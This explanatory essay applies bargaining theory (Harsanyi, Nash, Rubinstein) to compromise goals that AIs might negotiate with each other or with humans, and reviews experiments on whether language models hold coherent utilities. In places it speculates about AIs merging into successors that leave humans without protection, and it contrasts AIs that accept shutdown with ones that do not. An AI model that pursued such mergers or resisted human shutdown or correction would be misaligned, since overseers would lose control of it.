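# Bargaining power and the weights in compromise goals between AIs and humans

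## What is a compromise goal, and what do its weights mean?

A compromise goal is a single goal that several parties with different aims agree to pursue together. Economists and AI researchers usually write it as a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. A party's utility function scores outcomes by how much that party wants them, and its weight is the number that multiplies its utility in the sum. For two parties, the compromise goal is w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂. AI systems with different goals might one day prefer such a merger to a fight over the same resources, and people would then care a great deal how much their own wishes counted in it. Nobody has yet observed such a bargain among AIs or between AIs and people. Work on the subject so far consists of theorems, some experiments on language models that bear on the question indirectly, and a good deal of informal speculation.

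Two developers might each train an AI, one to prove as many theorems as it can and the other to restore as much forest as it can. Both AIs want land, electricity and money. So does a group of humans, which might be a state, a company or a body that speaks for everybody, and which wants homes, food and a say in what happens. The three parties could compete, or they could hand their resources to a new system that pursues a weighted sum of what all three want. That system would build data centres where trees grow badly and plant trees where power is scarce.

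In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the engineer Wei Dai (2008) argued that AIs would find this second course unusually attractive. Dai compared them with companies. Two companies that trade spend money on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners of the merged firm must then keep monitoring its managers. AIs could merge by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their assets. They would have to check only once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought it possible that any society of AIs would merge voluntarily into one.

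The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live well among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need law among themselves, so humans would lose that protection. If so, humans outside the merger would be in a poor position, and the terms on which they could join it would be important.

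### Utility functions, the frontier and the fallback

Utility in this sense is not a measure of pleasure. It comes from choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with fruit. Somebody likes bananas most and coconuts least, so set the banana at 1 and the coconut at 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and, say, a 70% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7. The method works for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms:

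- the person can compare any two prospects;
- the comparisons are transitive;
- mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it;
- no prospect is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed.

The utility of a gamble is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

The choice of endpoints was arbitrary. Using grapes and lemons instead would give different numbers, but we could convert the old numbers to the new ones by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both scales describe the same preferences equally well, so a utility function has no natural zero or unit.

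The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. If an agreement falls short of it, at least one party could do better without making anyone else worse off. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch gives the example of two nations that might jointly deploy a powerful AI system. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each builds its own, so the disagreement point may be an arms race. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash modeled such situations mathematically and proposed a rule for picking one point on the frontier.

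### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

The parties might prefer to multiply their utilities, or to maximise the lower of the two, instead of adding them. The usual justification for a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 1991) states the theorem this way. If every individual's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group respects unanimity among its members, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, possibly plus a constant.

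The proof is less mysterious than it looks. Here is Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, with the two AIs in place of their fruit-eaters. Score the joint outcome in which both AIs get their best result as 1, and the one in which both get their worst as 0. Let w₁ be the group's score when the first AI gets its best and the second its worst, and w₂ the score in the reverse case. Now suppose each AI could also get a middling result, worth a to the first and b to the second, and compare two coin-flips:

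- Heads, both AIs get their middling result; tails, both get their worst.
- Heads, the first gets its middling result and the second its worst; tails, the other way round.

Each AI has a 50% chance of its middling result in either coin-flip, so both AIs are indifferent between the two, and a group that respects unanimity must be too. The first coin-flip is worth half of x, where x is the group's score for "both middling". In the second, the outcome where only the first AI gets its middling result is worth w₁·a, because the group has to follow the first AI's preferences when the other is unaffected. Likewise, the outcome where only the second AI gets its middling result is worth w₂·b. The second coin-flip is therefore worth half of w₁·a + w₂·b, and setting the two coin-flips equal gives x = w₁·a + w₂·b.

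Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not determine the weights, and *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) lists what remains open. If the group need only be indifferent whenever all its members are, a weight can be zero or even negative; a stronger unanimity condition makes all the weights positive. The weights may also not be unique: if two AIs have identical preferences, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. Equal weights require a further axiom, anonymity, under which it makes no difference who occupies which position. Anonymity is an added moral demand, and a strong party in a negotiation can decline it.

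Critch derives the weighted sum from bargaining, without ethical assumptions. If a machine can randomise among its policies, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, with non-negative weights. (Critch counts a policy as Pareto optimal if no other is strictly better for both players, which is slightly more lenient than the definition above.) So if the parties agree on a policy from the frontier, the machine will act as if it had weights, even if they never discussed any. This is true of every point on the frontier, including those where one party gets almost nothing. Each player's expected utility must be calculated from that player's own beliefs, and Critch shows that where those beliefs differ, the priority given to each player must shift over time.

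### Why a weight means nothing without a scale

Suppose the theorem-proving AI rates two plans at 6 and 2, and the forest AI rates the same plans at 1 and 4. With equal weights the first plan wins, 7 to 6. Now write the forest AI's utilities on a scale with units half as large, so that it rates the plans at 2 and 8. Its preferences are exactly what they were, and the weights are still equal, but the second plan now wins, 10 to 8. Doubling a party's scale has the same effect as doubling its weight. (Moving the zero does no harm, since that adds the same amount to every plan.)

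So "equal weights" means nothing until the units are fixed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always choose scales that build in the weights, which turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. A compromise that gives humans a thousandth of the weight on one pair of scales gives them equal weight on another, and the AI behaves the same way in both cases.

The obvious remedy is to agree on a common way of setting the scales, but the result can then depend on which outcomes are counted as possible. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* recommends that an AI serving many people normalise each person's utility function and then add them. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) A common method of normalising sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and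 its best at 1. Suppose the humans' ordinary options run from 0 to 10, and someone adds one option worth 100 to them. Normalising now divides everything by 100 instead of 10, so the humans' preferences count a tenth as much as before in every choice among ordinary options. A party could therefore negotiate a favourable weight and still lose influence through the normalisation.

### Why a weight is not a share

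Even with the scales fixed, a party can't tell from its weight alone how much it will receive. Suppose parties A and B have three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), where the first number is A's utility and the second is B's. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 7.

| A's weight | Score of (10, 0) | Score of (0, 10) | Score of (7, 7) | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
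| 0.20 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 10 |

The third option, (7, 7), wins for any weight on A between 0.3 and 0.7. Within that range, A's weight could fall by more than half without reducing A's payoff. Below 0.3, A gets nothing, so a weight of 0.2 gives it nothing rather than a fifth. At exactly 0.3, the options (0, 10) and (7, 7) tie, and so does any lottery between them. If the parties want A to have an expected payoff of 3.5, they have to write the lottery into the deal, because no weight makes that lottery the only best choice.

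The formula does not include the disagreement point. If A could secure 3 on its own, it would refuse a weight of 0.2, and its fallback can affect what the machine does only by leading A to refuse.

A well-known illustration of merging has the same problem. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines one AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both know that the first would win a war with 60% probability, so instead of fighting they merge into a successor that pursues "a 60-40 mix". One advantage over splitting the universe in two is that the successor can make paperclips from whatever suits paperclips and thumbtacks from the rest. But if all matter suits both equally well, and each AI's utility rises in proportion to the amount of its product, then weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce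 a universe of paperclips and no thumbtacks, because every ton scores higher as paperclips. The weights yield a 60-40 split of matter if each AI's utility grows with the logarithm of the amount of its product, so that each additional ton adds less utility than the last. Other utility functions give different splits.

### Where AIs might negotiate such a goal

Alexander's AIs rewrite their own programming, which is far from how anyone builds AI now. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) includes a more familiar example, in which AIs might bargain over the model spec of a jointly trained successor. A model spec is the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Even if the spec contains no numbers, a successor trained on it will sometimes have to favour one party's wishes over another's, and the rate at which it trades them off is in effect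 a weight. In DiGiovanni's model, each AI credibly reports what it demands and what it would do if talks failed, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are incompatible, each AI carries out its fallback.

Language models might also negotiate in words, without exchanging utility functions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that they could make value-based commitments to one another and test proposed agreements by whether each party could justify them to the others. It leaves open how to catch an agent that only pretends to have principles, which is most of the difficulty when the stakes are large. Among experiments, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) comes fairly close to this kind of negotiation. Its training set-up uses 25 pairs of opposed personas, and a judge model decides whether the two agents have settled on one shared plan for a user's request. But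 the agents agree only on a plan for that request, whereas a compromise goal would govern every later plan.

Dai observes in a later post that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't. Humans who insist on that control may want something that no choice of weights can express.

### Do today's models have utility functions to combine?

All of this assumes that each party has a utility function. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a post from February 2023, objects that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that if they don't, talk of merging their utility functions is not much better than talk of merging humans' utility functions. One possible reply is that the functions don't need to be explicit. It would be enough to find the part of each network that scores outcomes and have the successor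 average the two scores. But the scores of two black boxes share no scale, so the problem of units returns.

The evidence on current models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave language models many forced choices between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit improved steadily with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the preferences tested formed a cycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), applied a harder test to a subset of the same outcomes. They wrote each outcome in seven versions, from a weak to a strong form of whatever makes it desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose a stronger version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a weaker one. Across 16 model configurations, this held in only 59.5% of cases on average,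 and in 80.1% for the best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When asked to compare two versions directly, the models picked the stronger one about 97% of the time, so confusion about the ordering cannot explain the failures.

The test is strict because a single small dip among seven points counts as a failure, and the general trend was nearly always in the right direction. These models seem to have something like a utility function, with a lot of local disorder. Larger size did not eliminate the disorder. With reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

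Bargaining also requires that a party act on its preferences, and the results on this are worse for the theory. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models had room to improve, since work done after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Disbelief in the sponsor's promises might explain the result, but the models did not ignore the promises altogether, since promises to fund harmful causes made their work worse. If an AI doesn't do better work to bring about an outcome it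 prefers, it may not give up much for that outcome in a negotiation either.

Humans have this problem too, because they would probably rely on AI systems to state their preferences in any complicated negotiation. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on a similar task. Each model was given a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for each of several flights, apartments or hotel rooms. It was also asked, for pairs of these at listed prices, what price change would leave the person indifferent between them. The two sets of answers should fit one set of dollar values, but they showed large, persistent disagreements. Rescaling a party's utilities has the same effect as changing its weight, so if a human delegation's measured utilities depend on how the questions were phrased, its effective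 weight does too.

For present-day models, w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ is an idealisation. Two ways of eliciting U₁ can give two different functions, and a successor could give the agreed weight to one while neglecting the other. More capable systems may come closer to the ideal. Dai, who had earlier argued against equating intelligence with optimisation, still thought that once a mind had settled its open philosophical questions, the pursuit of its remaining goals could be treated as optimisation. The theory's account of leverage depends less on this idealisation. DiGiovanni's model assumes only that the AIs can make demands and have a fallback option, not that they maximise expected utility.

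On one view, the weights such parties would settle on depend on power, meaning what each party could get, or do to the others, without a deal. Alexander's merger in proportion to strength is an example. A rival view is that the weights depend on merit, meaning what each party deserves because of its contribution, needs or moral standing.

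## How does bargaining turn power into weights?

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) argues that "compromise bargains are necessarily weighted by power", though he concedes that most people feel everyone deserves an equal say in the outcome. Even if a party's own goal counts every organism equally, the compromise will still give more to the stronger party. Power here means the probability that a party would win if the sides fought until one of them took everything. Tomasik guesses that this probability is roughly proportional to a party's financial, political, cultural and technological resources, adjusted for its prospects of growth. A small movement that expects to grow should therefore not settle early for terms that reflect its present size.

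"Necessarily" is a strong word, and Tomasik offers a worked example rather than a proof. Bargaining theory supplies much of what is missing.

In the example, two ideologies race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side scores its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0. A compromise can be better than a fight because the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of termites, so the welfarists can start with the changes that the ecologists mind least. Tomasik uses the frontier v = 100 − u²/100, where u is the welfarists' utility and v is the ecologists'. Raising the welfarists' utility from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' by 1 point, and raising it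 from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' by 19.

Suppose the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning. A fight is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists, so the disagreement point is (20, 80). That point alone rules out most weights. A successor that gives the welfarists a weight of w, and the ecologists 1 − w, will choose u = 50w/(1 − w). The welfarists refuse any u below 20, and the ecologists refuse any u above 44.7 because it leaves them with less than 80, so w has to lie between 0.29 and 0.47. Equal weights would produce (50, 75), so the ecologists would rather fight. If the welfarists' chance of winning were only 1%, the acceptable weights would run from 0.02 to 0.17.

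In this modest form, Tomasik's thesis assumes only that no party accepts a deal worth less to it than fighting. That leaves a range of possible splits. Tomasik notes that every efficient split in this range is stable in the sense that if one side insists on its share, the other can only accept the rest or wreck the deal by asking for more. To predict a single split, we need further assumptions about how the parties bargain.

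### Nash's rule

Nash proposed that the parties will settle where the product of their gains over the disagreement point is largest. This rule follows from four axioms. The agreement must be on the Pareto frontier. It must not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally, which is how Nash expressed the assumption that they are equally skilled bargainers. And if the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they must still choose it when some of the other deals are ruled out.

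To prove this, we choose units so that each party gains exactly 1 at the point with the largest product of gains. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and the original point otherwise would have a product above 1. Next, we enlarge the set of deals until it is symmetric and reaches, but doesn't cross, the line where the gains sum to 2. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). The last axiom lets us remove the added deals without changing the answer.

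Nash intended his bargaining solution as a prediction about highly rational people who know each other's preferences. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that one can also read such a rule as advice to an arbitrator, and that an axiom that suits one reading may not suit the other. Kıbrıs also explains that without the symmetry axiom, the parties maximise (u₁ − d₁)^a₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^a₂. Here d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs, and the bargaining exponents a₁ and a₂ represent differences in bargaining power that the disagreement point leaves out.

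### From the product to the weights

The product looks nothing like a compromise goal, which is a weighted sum. But the deal that maximises the product also maximises a weighted sum, with weights

wᵢ = aᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ),

where uᵢ is what party i gets in that deal. To see why, take the logarithm of the product, a₁·ln(u₁ − d₁) + a₂·ln(u₂ − d₂). If party i's utility rises by a tiny amount, the logarithm rises by wᵢ times that amount. Suppose some other deal had a higher weighted sum at these weights. The parties could then mix a tiny probability of it into the Nash deal, and the logarithm would go up. But the Nash deal already had the highest logarithm, so no such deal exists.

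Nash's own example shows the weights at work. Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. The largest product comes when Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. With equal exponents the weights are 1/12 and 1/5, or in whole numbers, 5 for Bill and 12 for Jack. Now forget the bargaining and simply give each item to the person with the higher weighted utility:

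| Item | First owner | Bill's utility × 5 | Jack's utility × 12 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 10 | 48 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 10 | 24 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 10 | 12 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 10 | 24 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 20 | 12 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 50 | 12 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 20 | 12 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 30 | 24 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 10 | 24 | Jack |

The result is the same swap. A machine with these weights would carry out the bargain without knowing that there had been one.

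Here the weights result from the bargaining. After Bill and Jack negotiate over a whip and a knife, an observer can compute the weights. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, traces the link between Nash's solution and utility weights to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1969, and notes that it doesn't settle how weights might actually form. For AIs that have to write a goal into a successor, the simplest process would be to agree on the outcome first and then solve for the weights.

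### Weights move with power but do not equal it

For the two ideologies at odds of 20 to 80, the product of their gains is (u − 20)(20 − u²/100). Tomasik tabulates it in steps of 2 and finds the maximum at about (34, 88). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3u² − 40u − 2000 = 0, so the exact maximum is at u = 33.3 and v = 88.9. The welfarists gain 13.3 and the ecologists 8.9. The reciprocals of these gains are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the weights are 0.4 for the welfarists and 0.6 for the ecologists. The paper *The Nash bargaining solution* provides a check: the ratio of the parties' gains must equal the rate at which the frontier trades one utility for the other, and here both are two thirds.

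Repeating the calculation for other odds gives this:

| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Weights both would accept for the welfarists | Nash weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 | 99.6 | 0.02–0.17 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 88.9 | 0.29–0.47 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 60.8 | 63.1 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 84.8 | 28.1 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 99.2 | 1.5 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.66 |

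More power always brings more weight, but the two numbers differ. A 1% chance of winning brings a weight of 0.11, and a 99% chance brings only 0.66. The weight stops at two thirds because of the frontier's shape, since at that weight the successor already gives the welfarists everything. So an analyst who knew only that a party's weight was 0.63 could not tell whether it was slightly stronger than its rival or four times as strong.

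The weights in the table hold only for scales from 0 to 100, but the outcomes under Nash's rule are the same whatever units the parties use, so bargaining over outcomes is safer in this respect than bargaining over weights.

The party with the smaller gain gets the larger weight. The ecologists gain less because their fallback is already good, and a successor has to value their utility highly to keep them above 80. The formula is harder to accept when failure would be a disaster, because the party with more to lose gets less weight. *On the relation between Nash bargaining solution and the weighting method* (2003) considers what happens as the disagreement point gets ever worse in fixed proportions: the weights approach the reciprocals of what each party stands to lose. On Tomasik's frontier, two parties with equally terrible fallbacks would end near (50, 75). If the welfarists stood to lose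 twice as much as the ecologists, they would get about 25 instead of 50.

### Would a different rule change the answer?

Nash's last axiom is the contested one. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, records that Nash had misgivings about it, and that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because the deals that disappear may all have favoured the same party. Suppose every deal worth more than 34 to the welfarists becomes impossible. Their best hope, given that the ecologists won't go below 80, falls from 44.7 to 34, while the ecologists' best hope stays at 96. Nash's solution still gives the welfarists 33.3, taking no account of this loss.

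Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule whose outcome can change when unchosen deals are removed. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get. With the full frontier, those largest gains are 24.7 and 16, both sides get about 55% of them, and the deal is (33.5, 88.8). If the deals above 34 are removed, the welfarists' part falls from 33.5 to 29.8. The rule replaces Nash's contested axiom with the requirement that a party should not end up worse off when new deals appear that leave the other side's largest possible gain unchanged.

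The equal-gains rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both sides the same increase in utility over the disagreement point. Its weakness is that it needs a common unit for the two sides' utilities. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff the candidate will charge on European goods. The candidate's utility is the tariff t, the Union's is 1 − t, and without a deal both get 0. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all give a tariff of one half. Doubling the Union's utilities to 2(1 − t) doesn't change its preferences, and the tariff stays at one half under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Under equal gains it rises to two thirds, which leaves the Union worse off.

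Here is what the welfarists would get under each rule:

| Rule | 1% chance of winning | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.1 | 33.3 | 60.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.4 | 33.5 | 60.8 |
| Equal gains | 2.0 | 30.6 | 61.8 |

At odds of 20 to 80, switching rules moves the welfarists by at most 3 points, while raising their chance of winning to 50% moves them by at least 27, so the disagreement point matters much more than the rule. The choice of rule matters more to a very weak party. With a 1% chance of winning, the welfarists get a third as much under the equal-gains rule as under the other two, because the ecologists start at 99 and can gain at most one point, and the rule limits the welfarists to the same gain.

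All three rules count fighting strength once, in the disagreement point, and then divide the surplus by a principle that ignores it. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, think this is a mistake. In their example, two siblings must divide ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven euros, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Nash's rule splits the seven-euro surplus evenly, so the siblings end with 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings should first secure the two euros and one euro they would get in a dispute. A new dispute over the remaining seven would again favor the stronger sibling, and they can secure what each would expect to get from that too. Repeating this step until nothing is left gives 6.67 and 3.33, the two-to-one ratio of their strength. On a straight frontier like this one, the result matches Nash's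 formula with exponents of 2 and 1.

They object that under Nash's solution, the more destructive the conflict, the closer the split comes to equality, however unequal the fighters. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Securing a partial agreement first makes sense if the parties can honour it while they fight over the rest, as siblings in court can. If a fight over anything would become a fight over everything, no partial agreement would hold, and the argument for sharing the surplus by strength loses its basis. Theorists haven't settled how far the choice of axioms should reflect strength. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) defends a weakened form of Nash's contested axiom, arguing that it suits cases where a solution ought to reflect the players' bargaining power.

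### Patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) adds offers and counter-offers, which Nash's formula leaves out. Party A proposes a division of a pie. Party B accepts or, one round later, makes a counter-proposal, and they alternate, with no limit on rounds, until one accepts. The parties lose value only through delay. Suppose each round of waiting reduces the value of a slice by 9% for A and 1% for B. The proposer must offer the other party just enough that it gains nothing by waiting. So A must offer B 99% of what B would get as the next proposer, and B must offer A 91% of what A would get as the next proposer. Only one pair of offers meets both conditions. The parties agree at once, and A gets about 10% of the pie if A proposes first and about 9% if B does.

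As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, and A's share approaches B's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. A party nine times as impatient as the other therefore gets a tenth of the pie. In the version with fixed costs, each round of delay costs each party a set amount. If the party with the lower cost goes first, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference in costs.

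*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected the two theories by showing that alternating offers lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, provided that the analyst chooses the right disagreement point. A later survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), shows that each party's bargaining exponent is the reciprocal of its discount rate, so the more patient party has the larger exponent. If talks might also collapse, the probability of collapse is added to both rates. For example, when the discount rates are 9% and 1% a year, the impatient party's share is a tenth. Adding a 7% yearly chance that the talks collapse and leave both parties with nothing changes the exponents to 1/16 and 1/8, which raises that share to a third. When the risk of collapse is much larger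 than either discount rate, the exponents are nearly equal, so patience matters little, and the disagreement point is whatever the parties would get after a collapse.

People don't bargain exactly as Rubinstein's model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness shaped the results along with rational calculation. The model that best fit the data allowed for people's tendency to refuse unequal offers.

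### Fallbacks that count and fallbacks that don't

An outside option matters only if it is better than the deal its owner would get anyway. Suppose two equally patient parties divide a pie of size 1, and A has an alternative worth 0.3 elsewhere. If we treat 0.3 as A's disagreement payoff, Nash's rule gives A 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, which is 0.65. In the alternating-offers model, A gets 0.5, the same as without the alternative, because B knows that A would be giving up 0.5 for 0.3 by leaving. If the alternative is worth 0.6, A can credibly threaten to leave, so A gets exactly 0.6 and B keeps 0.4.

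The disagreement point in this model is what the parties receive while talks continue, or after an accident ends them. During a strike, it is the income that the union's members and the firm still receive. Binmore and colleagues observe that models of wage negotiations commonly use the wages that other firms would pay instead.

This makes a large difference to Tomasik's example. Suppose neither ideology gets anything while the talks continue, both are equally patient, and either may leave to start the fight. Talks alone would give the welfarists 57.7 and the ecologists 66.7. But the ecologists can get 80 by fighting, so the agreement must give them 80. It need not give them more, so the whole surplus goes to the welfarists, the weaker side, who get 44.7 instead of 33.3. With odds of 1 to 99, the welfarists would get 10 instead of 6.1.

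Whether the fight is a disagreement point or an outside option depends on who controls its timing. A race to build the first general AI continues while the parties talk, and either side may win it on any day. That is a risk of collapse, so Nash's rule with (20, 80) as the disagreement point is the right model. A war that somebody would have to declare is closer to an outside option. The outside option principle is also fragile, because it assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a party can also leave as soon as its own offer is refused, the model has several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes the threat that an offer is final.

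A party might also try to make the fallback worse for the other side. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash extended the theory to cases where each party first commits to what it would do if talks failed, so the parties compete over the disagreement point too.

### Attitudes to risk

If the candidate country in the European tariff example becomes more risk-averse, so that its utility is √t instead of t, Nash's rule sets the tariff at a third instead of a half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets it at 0.38. A party that fears the talks will fail accepts a worse deal to avoid that, and Kıbrıs cites a general result that under either rule a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

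The weights move the opposite way. At a tariff of a third, the candidate gains 0.58 and the Union 0.67. The reciprocals of these gains give the candidate a weight of 0.54, up from 0.50, even though it has lost a third of its tariff. Both parties' scales still run from 0 to 1, so a change of units can't explain the increase. Anyone who judged the candidate's success by its weight would conclude that it had done better when it had done worse.

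Attitudes to risk are also easy to misreport. Under Nash's rule, a party always does at least as well by claiming the least risk-averse preferences that fit its known ranking of the outcomes. If both parties do this when dividing a single good, each gets half, whatever their real attitudes.

### Being useful to the other side

Even in Tomasik's account, the weights depend on more than fighting strength. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and has twice the power of another, which wants staples. Tomasik represents each goal as an arrow with a length proportional to the AI's power and adds the arrows, which gives two thirds of the resources to paperclips and one third to staples. But if the staple-maker knows a design for staples with room for paperclips inside, it has something to trade. It wouldn't bother to add the paperclips on its own, but in a negotiation it can offer to add them in return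 for more than a third of the resources, which leaves both AIs better off.

Tomasik leaves the final terms open, but we can find them with Nash's rule if we assume that resources spent on staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips alone. Let s be the fraction of resources that goes to staples. The staple-maker gets s and the paperclip-maker gets 1 − s/2, compared with one third and two thirds if they fight. The product of their gains over fighting is largest at s = 1/2. The staple-maker's share of the resources rises from a third to a half, although its chance of winning a fight has not changed. The paperclip-maker's utility rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

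Tomasik accepts this qualification to "weighted by power". Each party's fallback sets a floor on what that party gets, but how much it gets above the floor depends partly on what it can do for the other party. A party with little chance of winning a fight can still have leverage if the stronger party wants something that only the weaker one will provide.

### When the frontier is straight

In the paperclip deal, the staple-maker gains 1/6 and the paperclip-maker gains 1/12, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3. A successor with those weights scores a division at (2/3)(1 − s/2) + (1/3)s, which equals 2/3 for every value of s. It therefore has no reason to prefer the agreed half to making no staples or only staples. Any other weights would make it put all the material to a single use, as with Alexander's paperclips and thumbtacks.

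The frontier in this case is a straight line, so any weights under which a compromise maximizes the weighted sum make every other point on the line equally good. Kıbrıs likewise observes that maximizing the sum of utilities is sure to pick a single outcome only if the set of possible deals has a strictly curved edge. In Rubinstein's model, a party nine times as impatient as the other gets a tenth of the pie, instead of the half it would get if both were equally impatient. Its exponent and its share shrink in the same proportion, so the formula gives the two parties equal weights in either case, and the difference in bargaining power affects only the division.

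Several kinds of bargain produce straight frontiers. One is a bargain over money between parties who value each extra dollar equally, where Nash's rule gives both the same profit. Another is a bargain between parties who have completely opposed goals and don't mind risk. Tomasik acknowledges in a footnote that such parties gain nothing by compromising, because a sure split is worth as much to them as a gamble on winning everything. Straight frontiers also arise when goals have increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent for which the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of the whole, so it prefers a coin-flip for everything over a guaranteed half. The best deals between two such agents are lotteries in which one or the other wins everything, and the expected utilities of these lotteries form a straight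 line.

The parties can avoid the problem with a lottery. They negotiate over probabilities instead of weights, make one draw that they both trust, and build whichever successor it selects. In the paperclip case, an even chance between a successor that makes only paperclips and one that makes only the combined staples has the same expected value for each AI as the agreed deal. Either successor is an ordinary maximiser with clear instructions. However, the loser would want to draw again, so the parties must hand over their resources before they know the result.

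They can also divide the resources and write the quantities into the agreement. For a civilisation about to spread through space, Tomasik considers giving each faction its own region, or having all of them agree on one mixed payload to send everywhere. With a mixed payload, no faction is tempted to colonise more than its share. Separate regions bring back the problem of usefulness, because a staple-maker with its own half of the resources has no reason to make paperclips as well. The paperclip-maker would then get 0.5, less than the 0.67 it expects from a fight, so the agreement would have to specify what each side makes as well as how much it owns. An equal division also fails for two evenly matched agents with increasing returns. Each would get a quarter of the value of total victory from its half, but an even chance of winning a fight that destroys nothing is worth half that value, which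 only the lottery can match.

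## Do negotiators reward merit or power?

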